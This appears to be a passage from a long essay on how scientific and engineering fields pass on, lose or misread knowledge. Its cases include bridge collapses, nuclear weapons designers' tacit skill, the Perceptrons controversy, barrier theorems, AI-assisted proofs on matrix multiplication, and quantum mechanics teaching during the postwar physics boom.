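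Doctoral students have to learn all this at the start of their careers. Sara Delamont and Paul Atkinson's *Doctoring Uncertainty* (2001) describes how they do so, drawing on research among doctoral students and their supervisors in British science departments, including biochemistry. As undergraduates, the students had done experiments that their teachers chose because they work. They were shocked when experiments failed again and again in their own research. Supervisors and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates) taught them that failure is normal and helped them acquire the manual skill to eventually get results. The students also learned to leave the failures out of their publications, so the next cohort reads about experiments that worked and gets the same shock.

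Experienced scientists still face this problem. *The Cycle of Doubt* (Woo and Walsh, 2025), based on observations of laboratory scientists, describes everyday tasks such as preparing samples and operating instruments as "riddled with potential failures". It examines how scientists cope with these failures, including what they blame. This can affect which ideas they treat as dead ends, because a scientist who blames the instrument will probably try again, while one who blames the idea may drop it.

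### Who gets told

The laser builders could have saved each other a lot of trouble, but apart from one government defence laboratory, the British groups hardly cooperated. In eight of the fifteen possible pairs among the other six, the two laboratories had not heard of each other's work on the laser. When Collins told them about each other, they arranged no new contacts. He once deliberately passed on news of useful progress from one laboratory to another, which did not follow it up.

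Nobody reported an outright refusal to let visitors in, but some hosts answered questions and volunteered nothing. This was an effective form of secrecy because a visitor who doesn't know what matters cannot ask about it. One scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Competition was the main reason, as with the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model, although these laboratories were hiding what worked and the firms were hiding dead ends. Smaller groups feared that larger ones would take their ideas and move faster. The defence laboratory was so far ahead that it had little to fear from helping, and it became the main British source of help until the number of enquiries became a burden.

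Such arrangements are bad for newcomers, because nearly every laboratory preferred to give information to people who had something to offer in return. Most of the useful contacts grew out of earlier exchanges or friendships. One began because a researcher had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory.

Students inside a laboratory do not have to bargain this way. In a related study, *Critical Mass and Pedagogic Continuity* (1997), Delamont, Odette Parry and Atkinson found that postdocs and older students do much of the daily teaching in laboratory sciences. A postdoc who saw the last cohort's experiments fail can warn the next cohort, and works closely enough with them to notice when they need a warning. Statistical studies of mentors have since tested whether such teaching makes a measurable difference.

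### When experienced people leave

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if countries stop designing nuclear weapons and the designers die without having taught successors, the weapons will in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention. Their main evidence, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, came from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. In the interviews, they asked how designers work and kept to unclassified matters.

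The designers had some of the world's fastest computers and the results of many tests. But one of them estimated that their programs explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. For the rest they relied on judgment, a feel for what would work and which parts of a program they could trust. New designers learned this judgment by working with senior ones. They needed about five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought it had about seventy. One designer tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook but failed, because it was "too dynamic".

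Senior designers also decided which ideas to drop. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test, and that he had seen men in tears at the reactions to their proposals. Young designers must have learned from such reactions much of what would fail, since most proposals never reached a test.

MacKenzie and Spinardi then compared these accounts with the history of the first weapons programmes. A spy had given the Soviet team a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, but the team still took four years to build its own version, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader recalled that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The British took five years, even though they had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory, and a manual that those people had helped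 to compile from memory.

These times are hard to interpret, because both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, and the British had fewer resources for doing so. The interviews may also be biased, because some designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and it suited them to say that nobody could learn their skill from documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have wanted to defend their programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge. Still, the claim that the skill would disappear was a prediction. The slow progress of the Soviet and British teams shows that documents were not enough for people who had never built a bomb, but it does not show that a country that had built one would lose the skill.

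The loss would not be complete either. Once the first bombs had exploded, everyone knew that the task was possible, and later teams could save effort by concentrating on a route that had already worked. A public success shows outsiders that an approach works even if they never meet the people behind it, but they rarely hear about the approaches the project gave up.

All these studies concern equipment. Collins chose experimental physicists because their skill is easy to see. He expected theorists to depend on tacit knowledge too, but did not know how to observe it. The best evidence on theoretical work comes from a participant, Thurston, whose rapid results had led other mathematicians to leave the theory of foliations. He also explains in his essay why papers alone convey so little. Two mathematicians talking to each other draw, gesture and interrupt when one is lost, but in writing they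 translate their ideas into symbols, which readers must translate back. Thurston lists seven ways of thinking about a derivative, including the slope of a line, a speed, and the view of a curve through ever stronger microscopes. He says the differences between these ideas begin to disappear when writers turn them into formal definitions, unless they take great care.

Specialists work around this by looking for the idea behind the text. Thurston compares them to someone who already understands toasters and can ignore the 16-page manual, while newcomers have only the manual. He does not think formalism completely displaces insight, because each generation rediscovers some of what was lost, and because a good name such as "group" can make an idea much easier to pass on. But rediscovery takes time and requires that people still enter the subject.

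### Techniques and abandoned ideas

Collins's first study covered only about a dozen laboratories, and the second covered mainly one group in Glasgow and its Russian visitor. Collins called the laser builders untypical. Their field was so new that they could not have learned much of the skill as students, which made its transfer unusually easy to see. In an established field, people acquire such skills during their training and may never notice.

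Interviews also rely on memory, which can be faulty. In his criticism of questionnaires, Collins quotes a theoretical physicist who said that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea. Thurston's essay and alignment researchers' own accounts of what they were taught have the same weakness. Collins reduced the problem by asking about fairly recent events and comparing people's answers with the equipment in front of him.

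Collins could eventually tell who had learned the technique, because the laser worked and the sapphire readings were real. An abandoned idea leaves no equipment to check, and, as Minsky pointed out, knowing what not to try leaves nothing to observe. These studies therefore provide mostly incidental evidence about ideas, like the remark about the laser that could not possibly work. To find out why researchers gave up an approach, and whether their successors knew the reason, someone has to be there at the time or work from documents written then.

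## Case histories of lessons forgotten, recovered and mistaken

Accident inquiries, old papers and published proofs show what people in a field believed before they knew the outcome. Historians and researchers have used them to reconstruct cases in which a field forgot a lesson, saved one before it was lost, or learned the wrong one.

### Bridges built beyond experience

When a large bridge collapses, a court or commission usually investigates, so engineers can later find out what its designers assumed. Paul Sibly studied such failures for his 1977 doctoral thesis, and that year he and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, published an article on them, *Structural accidents and their causes*. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, they examined 143 accidents. In several of the most famous, a well-established type of bridge turned out to have a weakness that its designers had not allowed for.

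| Year | Bridge | Type | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | The beams buckled sideways, and the ties, meant as a reserve of strength, added to their load |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Wind, for which the design allowed too little |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Parts under compression buckled during construction |
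| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Wind set the light, narrow deck in motion |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Steel plates buckled because of small imperfections and stresses left by welding |

Sibly and Walker concluded that the engineers had provided all the strength the accepted method required, but each had unwittingly introduced a kind of behaviour the method did not cover. In the early bridges of a type, some factor matters so little that designers can ignore it. As the bridges get longer or lighter, its effect grows until it can destroy one. Meanwhile the method keeps working and people stop asking why. In American Scientist (2004), Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote often about failure, quotes their summary that "the bases of the design methods were forgotten", along with their limits. He adds that the inspector who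 passed the Dee Bridge disliked the design, and virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well.

The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the most instructive case, because an earlier engineer had written about the danger. In the early nineteenth century, wind and marching soldiers had destroyed several suspension bridges. John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, reviewed these failures before building his own bridges and concluded that wind was the greatest danger. He stiffened his decks with trusses and diagonal cables. This worked so well that by the 1900s an aerodynamic failure seemed very unlikely, and designers began to leave out the cables as redundant. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and was far narrower for its length. It collapsed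 in a wind of 42 miles an hour, and its replacement was built with stiffening trusses, as Roebling's bridges had been.

It is less clear that anyone had forgotten Roebling's lesson. Several suspension bridges of the late 1930s moved visibly in the wind, and their engineers added cables while disagreeing about where to attach them. So the profession knew about the motion before the collapse, even if it did not understand the cause. Brady leaves open whether Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows bridge, disregarded these warnings or was unaware of them. Only the second would make the collapse a case of lost knowledge. Either way, a written record was not enough to prevent the collapse. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, observes that engineers have always published accounts of failures, but seem to have heeded them least when bridge building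 was changing fastest, between the 1840s and the 1930s.

Sibly and Walker's study is best known for the timing of the collapses, which came 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years apart. They suggested that thirty years may be long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next. They offered this as a point for discussion, not a serious observation, and it deserves no more weight than that, because there are only four intervals, between events they selected from 143 accidents after they had happened. Engineers also retire a few at a time, so forgetting alone would not produce collapses at regular intervals. Petroski's history suggests one way regular intervals could arise, though this is speculation about a handful of events. After the Tay disaster, engineers turned to cantilevers for large railway bridges, and after Quebec they preferred suspension bridges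 for the longest spans. Each time, they started again with a type that had most of its run of success still ahead of it.

Two of the collapses also fit the explanation poorly, because carelessness explains much of both without any forgotten limit. The Tay Bridge's individual spans were no longer than engineers of the time were used to. Its designer assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what may have blown the night it fell, and the president of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly built and badly maintained. A later study of photographs of the wreck points to metal fatigue in loose joints. At Quebec, a royal commission found the work disorganised, and the principal consulting engineer had never visited the site.

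Petroski extended the series in the early 1990s and speculated that another major failure might come around 2000. The most likely candidate was the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs directly from towers by straight cables. Spans were growing quickly, and the cables kept vibrating unexpectedly. No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed, but two new footbridges swayed so badly that the authorities closed them. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in 2000. Petroski counted these as fulfilling the prediction.

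The forecast was wrong: it named the wrong type of bridge, and neither footbridge fell. According to Brady, Petroski excluded the fatal 2007 collapse of a Minneapolis road bridge because undersized plates caused it, not a new kind of behaviour. A cycle that can include a swaying footbridge but exclude a fatal collapse is very hard to refute. Petroski set the next test for about 2030.

The footbridges are better evidence for Sibly and Walker's mechanism than for their timing. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the rate of their footsteps. Designers had always left this force out of their calculations, and it had never mattered. The new bridges were so long and light that their natural rate of sway was about the same. Once a bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. The Solferino had passed a test with 150 people dancing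 on it. Crowds had made large road bridges sway sideways in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but footbridge engineers generally treated these as anomalies. Sibly and Walker had described this pattern more than twenty years earlier.

### Proofs rescued by their specialists

Mathematicians have sometimes noticed a gap in knowledge between generations early enough to do something about it. In 1981 Michael Freedman proved the disc embedding theorem, which settled the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and helped him win a Fields Medal. Topologists often simplify spaces of five or more dimensions by sliding one part across a disc. The disc must not cross itself, which is easy to arrange when there is room to push it aside. In four dimensions there isn't enough room, so a disc generally crosses itself at isolated points, and removing one crossing tends to create others. In the 1970s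 Andrew Casson proposed repairing each crossing with another disc, then repairing that disc's crossings, and so on without end. Freedman showed that the resulting infinite tower has the same topology as an ordinary thickened disc.

Freedman explained the argument in person to a few experts. Others found it hard to learn from his 1982 paper or from his 1990 book with Frank Quinn. Many topologists used the theorem without having worked through the proof, and the people who could explain it were getting older. In 2013 Freedman gave a series of lectures, which an audience in Bonn followed by video. *The Disc Embedding Theorem* (Behrens et al., eds., 2021) grew out of those lectures and gives the proof in detail for readers who have no expert to ask.

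The classification of the finite simple groups was a much larger job. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The theorem sorts all of them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, in several hundred papers that run to more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the effort, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. For some twenty years, most mathematicians accepted the theorem because specialists told them it was proved, but one large case depended on a manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages.

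Gorenstein had meanwhile begun a second proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, which would put nearly the whole argument in one series of books. He died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. Lyons and Solomon continued with other co-authors and published the tenth volume in 2023, with more to come.

Nobody can know whether either proof would otherwise have been lost. Thurston thought that each generation rediscovers some of what the last one knew, and a few determined readers might have reconstructed Freedman's argument from the papers. People spent years on both projects that they could have spent on new results, because other mathematics depends on these theorems. No other results depend on an abandoned approach, so there is much less reason to recover it.

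A rewritten proof may also leave out what did not work. The second proof of the classification is shorter partly because its authors know the answer and can avoid detours the original researchers had to take. Readers therefore learn less about why those detours once seemed necessary, as with the textbooks Kuhn described. The disc embedding book preserves more of what made the problem hard, because readers cannot see the point of Casson's infinite tower until they learn why a single disc fails.

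### What people took from *Perceptrons*

A field can also remember a correct result and draw the wrong lesson from it. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify images. In its simplest form, it has fixed detectors that each respond to part of an image. It multiplies each detector's output by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Seymour Papert and Marvin Minsky, who later wrote *Negative Expertise*, proved that such machines cannot do certain simple tasks, no matter how long they train.

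The smallest example has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. Suppose the machine should output yes when exactly one input is 1. It must output no when both are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must output yes when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, so the machine also outputs yes when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights avoids this. Minsky and Papert proved the general result that, for images of any size, a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one of its detectors takes input from every point.

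An additional layer solves the two-input problem. One unit can respond when at least one input is 1, another when both are, and a final unit can output 1 when the first responds and the second does not. The theorems do not apply to networks that can adjust such intermediate layers, but in 1969 nobody had a practical way to train them. Minsky and Papert expected the extension to many layers to be "sterile", but they called this an intuitive judgment and said it was important to test it.

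Many AI researchers learned a simpler version, that the book had shown neural networks to be a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, drawing partly on interviews with people who had been involved, found in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that researchers had at first interpreted the results in several ways. Some groups had moved on to other work before the book appeared, because they could not train more than one layer. Olazaran attributes the simpler version largely to the success of the rival approach, which programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules. As that approach gained laboratories, funding and students, the story that neural networks had been refuted helped justify its position.

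The story omitted the obstacle that mattered, the lack of a way to train intermediate layers. Knowing about it would have given a student in 1975 a research problem to work on, but the verdict alone was a reason to choose another subject. As in Zollman's model, once most researchers had left, few remained to produce the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train such networks to do useful things, and interest returned quickly.

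Researchers later revised the history again, and some blamed Minsky and Papert for killing a promising field. Papert admitted that some hostility went into the book. But blaming the book alone is probably wrong too, because groups were already leaving the field. Olazaran interviewed people after the revival, when everybody knew which side had been right, which may have affected their memories. It is also unclear how much the mistake slowed progress, since the computers of the 1970s could have trained only very small networks.

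### What a barrier theorem rules out

People can misremember a barrier theorem, just as they misremembered *Perceptrons*, but unlike with lore, anyone who doubts what they have heard can look up the theorem's conditions. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the theory of computing blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch distinguishes proofs that a technique cannot succeed from authors' informal remarks that their own methods go no further.

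Gasarch's example of a formal barrier is the 1975 result on P versus NP, which rules out any proof that "relativizes", meaning that it still works when every computer has access to the same oracle. Around 1990, complexity theorists proved a theorem that does not relativize, IP = PSPACE. It shows that a fast checker that can question an all-powerful but untrustworthy expert can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes an oracle under which this equality fails so badly that the checker cannot even confirm everything a quantum computer can do.

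In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the natural proofs barrier, which limits a different strategy. To prove that no small circuit can solve a problem, researchers usually look for a property that the problem has and that no problem solvable by a small circuit has. In most known proofs, the property is also easy to test for, and nearly all random functions have it. Razborov and Rudich showed that such a property would distinguish truly random functions from the artificial randomness that small circuits can generate. Modern cryptography assumes that nobody can do this quickly. If that assumption is right, no proof of this kind can show that P differs from NP. A successful proof would also break pseudorandom generators, according to 凤凰网.

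In November 2026 AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers like the better-known determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant can be computed quickly by adding and multiplying, but the theorem shows that the number of such steps needed for the permanent eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof has two cases and handles one by diagonalization. Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), thinks that diagonalization should be what gets the proofs past the natural proofs barrier, though he did not yet know how they avoid the algebraic counterpart of the 1975 barrier. Someone who had learned only that diagonalization doesn't work on such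 questions would have discarded a method that turned out to be useful.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. VP ≠ VNP does not settle it, because circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Fortnow and Aaronson both know the barrier theorems well, but they disagree about whether a proof is near. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow wrote that there are no good approaches and that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. A week earlier, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Barrier theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they rule out methods but don't show how hard it will be to find another.

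A long series of failures is weaker evidence than a barrier theorem, even when an AI system produces them. OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given for the collection released in October 2026. Gasarch asks whether, if AI fails to solve a problem for ten years, people could assume that known techniques are insufficient. He thinks probably not, because AI may not find all the connections between different parts of mathematics in that time, and companies may lose interest and stop trying.

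### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is a good test of lore against theorems, because experts had both and the answer is now known. The standard way to multiply two matrices, here square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) reports that in 1969 Volker Strassen tried to prove that two 2-by-2 matrices need eight multiplications, but failed because seven are enough. Larger matrices can each be cut into four blocks and multiplied in the same way, with seven half-size products instead of eight. Repeating this at every scale reduces the total to about n^2.81.

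The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω. It cannot be below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. Many researchers thought it was exactly 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" in this over the decades. He was sceptical because they had no strong argument for it, though he had no strong argument for a higher value either.

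The theorems from this period were about methods. For decades, researchers lowered the known upper limit on ω with what Strassen called the laser method. They combined many copies of an auxiliary calculation that requires little computation for its size, usually one found by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. Then they set most of the inputs to zero, leaving a large number of separate matrix products. Coppersmith and Winograd reached 2.376 in 1990. By 2026 their successors had lowered the limit to 2.371177 (Zhou 2026, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*), an improvement of about 0.005 in 36 years.

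In *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2014), Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall explained part of the trouble by proving a limit on how far the laser method can go from Coppersmith and Winograd's starting point, however cleverly anyone applies it. *Barriers for rectangular matrix multiplication* (2020) credits this as the first barrier result for the problem, and *Further limitations of the known approaches for matrix multiplication* (2017) gives the limit as 2.3078. Alman's *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (2018) then showed that a much broader method with the same starting point could not get below 2.16805.

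Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam (2018), in *Barriers for fast matrix multiplication from irreversibility*, found a more general reason. Researchers can build an auxiliary calculation from simple multiplications and then extract independent multiplications from it, but they usually get fewer out than they put in. The calculation's irreversibility measures this loss, as the logarithm of the number put in divided by the logarithm of the number extracted, in the long run. A method that relies on one such calculation cannot give an exponent below twice that calculation's irreversibility. To get close to 2 this way, researchers would need a calculation that loses almost nothing.

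Multiplying polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2x + 5x², has this property. The product of two polynomials with *a* coefficients each has 2*a* − 1 coefficients, and a computer can find it with 2*a* − 1 multiplications by evaluating both polynomials at that many points. At least *a* independent multiplications can be extracted from the polynomial multiplication, so the irreversibility is at most log(2*a* − 1)/log *a*. When *a* is 1,000, the barrier is at most about 2.2, and it falls towards 2 as *a* grows.

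OpenAI's model used polynomial multiplication to get below 2.258 in September 2026 and to reach 9/4, or 2.25, in October. In the version by Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, matrices with a⁸ rows can be multiplied with about (2a − 1)¹⁸ multiplications, apart from factors that do not affect the exponent. The resulting upper limit on ω is:

18 log(2a − 1) / (8 log a)

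This is 2.48 when a is 1,000 and 2.36 when a is a million. As a grows, it approaches 18/8, or 9/4. The matrices involved are too large for this to be useful in software.

Amanov and colleagues published their explanation on 22 October, less than three weeks after the date on OpenAI's manuscript. Rafael Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), written the same month, builds the fast algorithms explicitly, which the original proof did not. Freedman's theorem went forty years without the kind of book that the book's eventual editors wanted. The new argument is far shorter, and many more people wanted to understand it immediately.

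Amanov and colleagues also proved a barrier for the new method. They assigned each calculation a value that none of the proof's permitted steps can increase. It follows that no combination of those steps can give matrix multiplication an exponent below 9/4. A new kind of step would not help unless it could increase this value, which someone proposing one could check. The theorem did not cover other methods, so in October it was still possible that one would do better, and even that ω was 2.

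On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better and that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some algorithm beat 9/4, it could be used repeatedly to compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than a minimum that companion papers had established, which is a contradiction. Multiplying n-by-n matrices of any size takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 1,000 rows, that is about 2.8 million, while the answer contains only a million numbers.

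So the experts' shared expectation was wrong, and all the barrier theorems were correct. The 2014 theorem was also useful in practice. It showed that the laser method could not get below 2.3078 from that starting point. The method therefore could not have reached the true value of 2.25, and researchers who took the theorem seriously had good reason to look elsewhere. Alman's limit of 2.16805 mattered less because no method can get that low.

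Maier suggests that the true value would explain why decades of work stalled near 2.37. It can explain only part of the stall, because 2.37 is still well above 2.25. The barriers, which are proofs that current methods cannot reach 2, explain more of it. But these proofs were also consistent with the mistaken expectation, since current methods could fall short either because they are poor or because 2 is impossible. Researchers who already believed in 2 therefore had no reason to change their minds.

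### What selected cases can establish

People tell these stories because of how they ended. Historians seldom write about expectations that proved correct, and nobody holds an inquiry when an engineer remembers the limits of a design method. The cases therefore don't show how often fields forget their lessons, or how often lore is right. Even in complexity theory the recent record is mixed. The VP ≠ VNP result was widely expected. But AI systems also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that certain puzzles take exponentially long to solve. That refutation led Aaronson to lower his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and after the VP ≠ VNP result he raised it to 96. The hundreds of problems that AI has settled since September would make a fairer sample if someone compared the answers with predictions experts had written down beforehand.

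A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. The history of suspension bridges shows that writing down a danger does not ensure that later designers act on it, and the perceptron controversy shows that a correct proof does not stop people from concluding more than it proves. Cases can also suggest causes, but Sibly and Walker could not separate the effect of a gap between generations from that of carelessness or commercial pressure, because they had no comparable group of engineers who had been taught the limits of their methods. Testing whether such teaching makes a difference requires records of many newcomers, including those who would not normally appear in case histories.

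## Records of student cohorts and their teachers

Universities keep lecture notes, examination papers and lists of doctorates, which cover ordinary students as well as those who later became famous. Historians have used these records to find out what a field taught each cohort, and other researchers have used them to compare the careers of students with different teachers. The fullest study of teaching during a boom covers American physics after the Second World War.

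### Physics classes during the boom

In the 1930s, the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States was growing at a rate that would double it in 18 years. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, found that it doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. By the mid-1950s, American universities produced as many physics doctorates every two years as they had between 1861 and 1929. Returning soldiers with government grants started the boom, and Cold War spending kept it going. The annual number of doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47 percent by 1980.

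The number of working physicists grew much more slowly. Kaiser gives a rate of 10.7 percent a year for the Soviet Union and describes a similar pace in the United States. At that rate, about 60 percent of physicists would have had at least five years' experience if nobody had left. So the field as a whole was not very short of experienced people, but those who taught had far more students at once.

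In *Quantum Legacies*, Kaiser (2020) describes what this did to courses in quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles. The theory predicts only the probabilities of different results, and under its uncertainty principle, a particle's position and momentum cannot both be exact at the same time. Its founders had argued for years about what its equations meant, including whether these limits were facts about nature or gaps in the theory.

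Robert Oppenheimer, who taught the subject at Berkeley to about two dozen students at a time, devoted nearly a fifth of his 1939 lecture notes to such puzzles. Before the first practical calculation, he went through clever schemes like Einstein's for getting round the uncertainty principle and showed why each one had to fail. In 1957 Hans Bethe told his class at Cornell, in one passing remark, that trying to get round the principle was as fruitless as designing a perpetual motion machine. Bethe was right, but his remark would have done little to help a student with a new scheme find the flaw in it.

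Kaiser compared surviving lecture notes from different universities to see whether class size mattered. He lists nine courses given between 1950 and 1961. Where he had no enrolment figures, he estimated them from the number of doctorates the department awarded four and five years later. These estimates matched the true figures where he could check them. Classes in some departments were still small in the early 1950s. Where enrolment was three times as high, the share of time spent on conceptual puzzles was only a fifth as large.

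Lothar Nordheim had a dozen students at Duke in 1950. In the first lecture he asked them how probabilities affect the idea of cause and effect, and he spent two more lectures on a single puzzling experiment. Freeman Dyson had nearly three times as many students at Cornell, and told them he would not follow the textbook closely because it contained "too much philosophy". Both men were highly skilled at calculation. Nordheim had directed a physics division in the wartime bomb project and was about to join the work on the hydrogen bomb, so a practical background did not by itself lead a physicist to leave such puzzles out of his teaching.

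Examinations changed too. From 1929 to 1969, Caltech's graduate students kept shared notebooks, the "Bone Books", in which they recorded their examiners' questions and how they had prepared. In the 1930s the examiners asked what the theory's equations meant physically and how observation in the theory differed from observation in older physics. By 1953 they were asking for standard calculations, and one student complained that his "analysis of paradoxes and queer logical points" had been no use. The Bone Books are a rare example of students writing down for the next cohort what they had found hard. They misled some readers once the examiners changed, and later entries recommended memorising the usual answers.

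In the early 1950s, Stanford took in ten to twelve new graduate students a year, and the faculty wrote comments on how each one had done in the oral examination. They stopped writing these comments as the intake rose; it reached 37 in 1969. The written examinations moved from essays to calculations, and the faculty considered true-or-false questions to save time on marking.

### Schiff's and Bohm's textbooks

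Leonard Schiff and David Bohm had both worked with Oppenheimer at Berkeley and credited his course as an influence on their own teaching, but they wrote very different textbooks. Schiff's *Quantum Mechanics* (1949) reaches the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of the theory, on page 21, while Bohm's *Quantum Theory* (1951) reaches it on page 191, after several chapters on the conceptual problems. Schiff covered those problems in a few pages, and physicists widely regarded his collection of homework problems as the best. Reviewers liked both books. One reviewer who compared them found that Schiff treated more applications but Bohm explained the physics of their shared topics more clearly.

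Schiff's book became the standard text, with new editions in 1955 and 1968. Bohm's had no second edition and was not reprinted until 1989. Class size may explain part of this, because Schiff's problems suited large classes, while Bohm had tried out his material on groups of about twenty. But politics probably mattered at least as much. Bohm had refused to name names to a congressional committee looking for Communists. He lost his post at Princeton months after his book came out and left for Brazil. Schiff became head of his department at Stanford and editor of the series that included his book. The two books show how differently the subject could be taught, but their sales are poor evidence of how large classes affected the teaching.

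Edward Gerjuoy, another member of Oppenheimer's old group, reviewed Schiff's second edition. He could see why a teacher would avoid the puzzles, because baffled students hardly know what to write down in such a lecture and the lecturer prefers not to examine them on it. But he asked whether Schiff had to move on from the puzzles so fast that a student "never has a chance to gauge their depth". He worried that a student could finish the book able to calculate but unaware of which part of the subject was hard.

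Kaiser and his assistants then collected every homework problem from the 33 American quantum mechanics textbooks written for first-year graduate students between 1949 and 1979. They found 6,261 problems, including many that appeared in several books. Only about 10 percent required students to discuss anything in words. The rest involved rearranging equations or working out integrals.

Discussion returned to teaching when student numbers fell. By 1974 first-year graduate enrolment had dropped more than 60 percent from its 1960s peak. That year Robert Eisberg and Robert Resnick published a textbook with a long list of discussion questions after each chapter. One concerned tunnelling, in which a particle gets through a barrier that it should not have enough energy to cross. Students had to find the fallacy in the claim that tunnelling cannot really happen because nobody can detect the particle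 on its way through. More than half of the problems in a 1976 textbook from Rice University were of this type. Stanford admitted only 16 new graduate students in 1972, and 40 percent of the problems in its examination that September called for short answers or essays, nearly double the share in the previous decade.

### How far enrolment explains the change

Kaiser found a correlation, but other changes over the same period may also help explain it. By the 1950s quantum mechanics had been so successful that teachers had less reason to dwell on its foundations. Richard Feynman told his students that questions of interpretation were unnecessary for further progress in physics. Research may also have contributed to the revival of the 1970s. In 1964 John Bell showed how experiments could settle one of the old arguments, and physicists published the first test in 1972.

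The pattern in other countries makes coincidence less likely. Britain and the Soviet Union also had booms in physics enrolment, and their textbooks contained few discussion problems until enrolment fell. France, West Germany and Austria had no large boom, and physicists there kept writing textbooks with long chapters on interpretation. However, the comparison covers only six countries, and the three with booms were also the first three to build nuclear weapons. Their governments wanted people who could calculate, so class size may not have been the only cause.

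Kaiser denies that any of this was a "dumbing down". The later editions of Schiff's book gave beginning graduate students problems that would have defeated leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier. Students became much better at calculating but spent less time on what the calculations meant. This may have been a sensible way to teach them, since most were going to use quantum mechanics rather than rebuild it.

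This had a drawback, though, because at least one of the neglected puzzles was a good research problem. Entanglement, in which measurements on two distant particles give linked results, had troubled Einstein and Schrödinger in the 1930s. MIT News' *How growth of the scientific enterprise influenced a century of quantum physics* reports that some key advances in understanding it came in the 1970s from physicists on the margins of the profession. They could not get onto the usual career path, so they were free to work on unfashionable questions. John Clauser, who shared the 2022 Nobel Prize for experiments on entanglement, met colleagues who did not think the subject was part of science. Many physicists had learned to avoid the question without learning a good reason to, as many researchers had with neural networks after *Perceptrons*.

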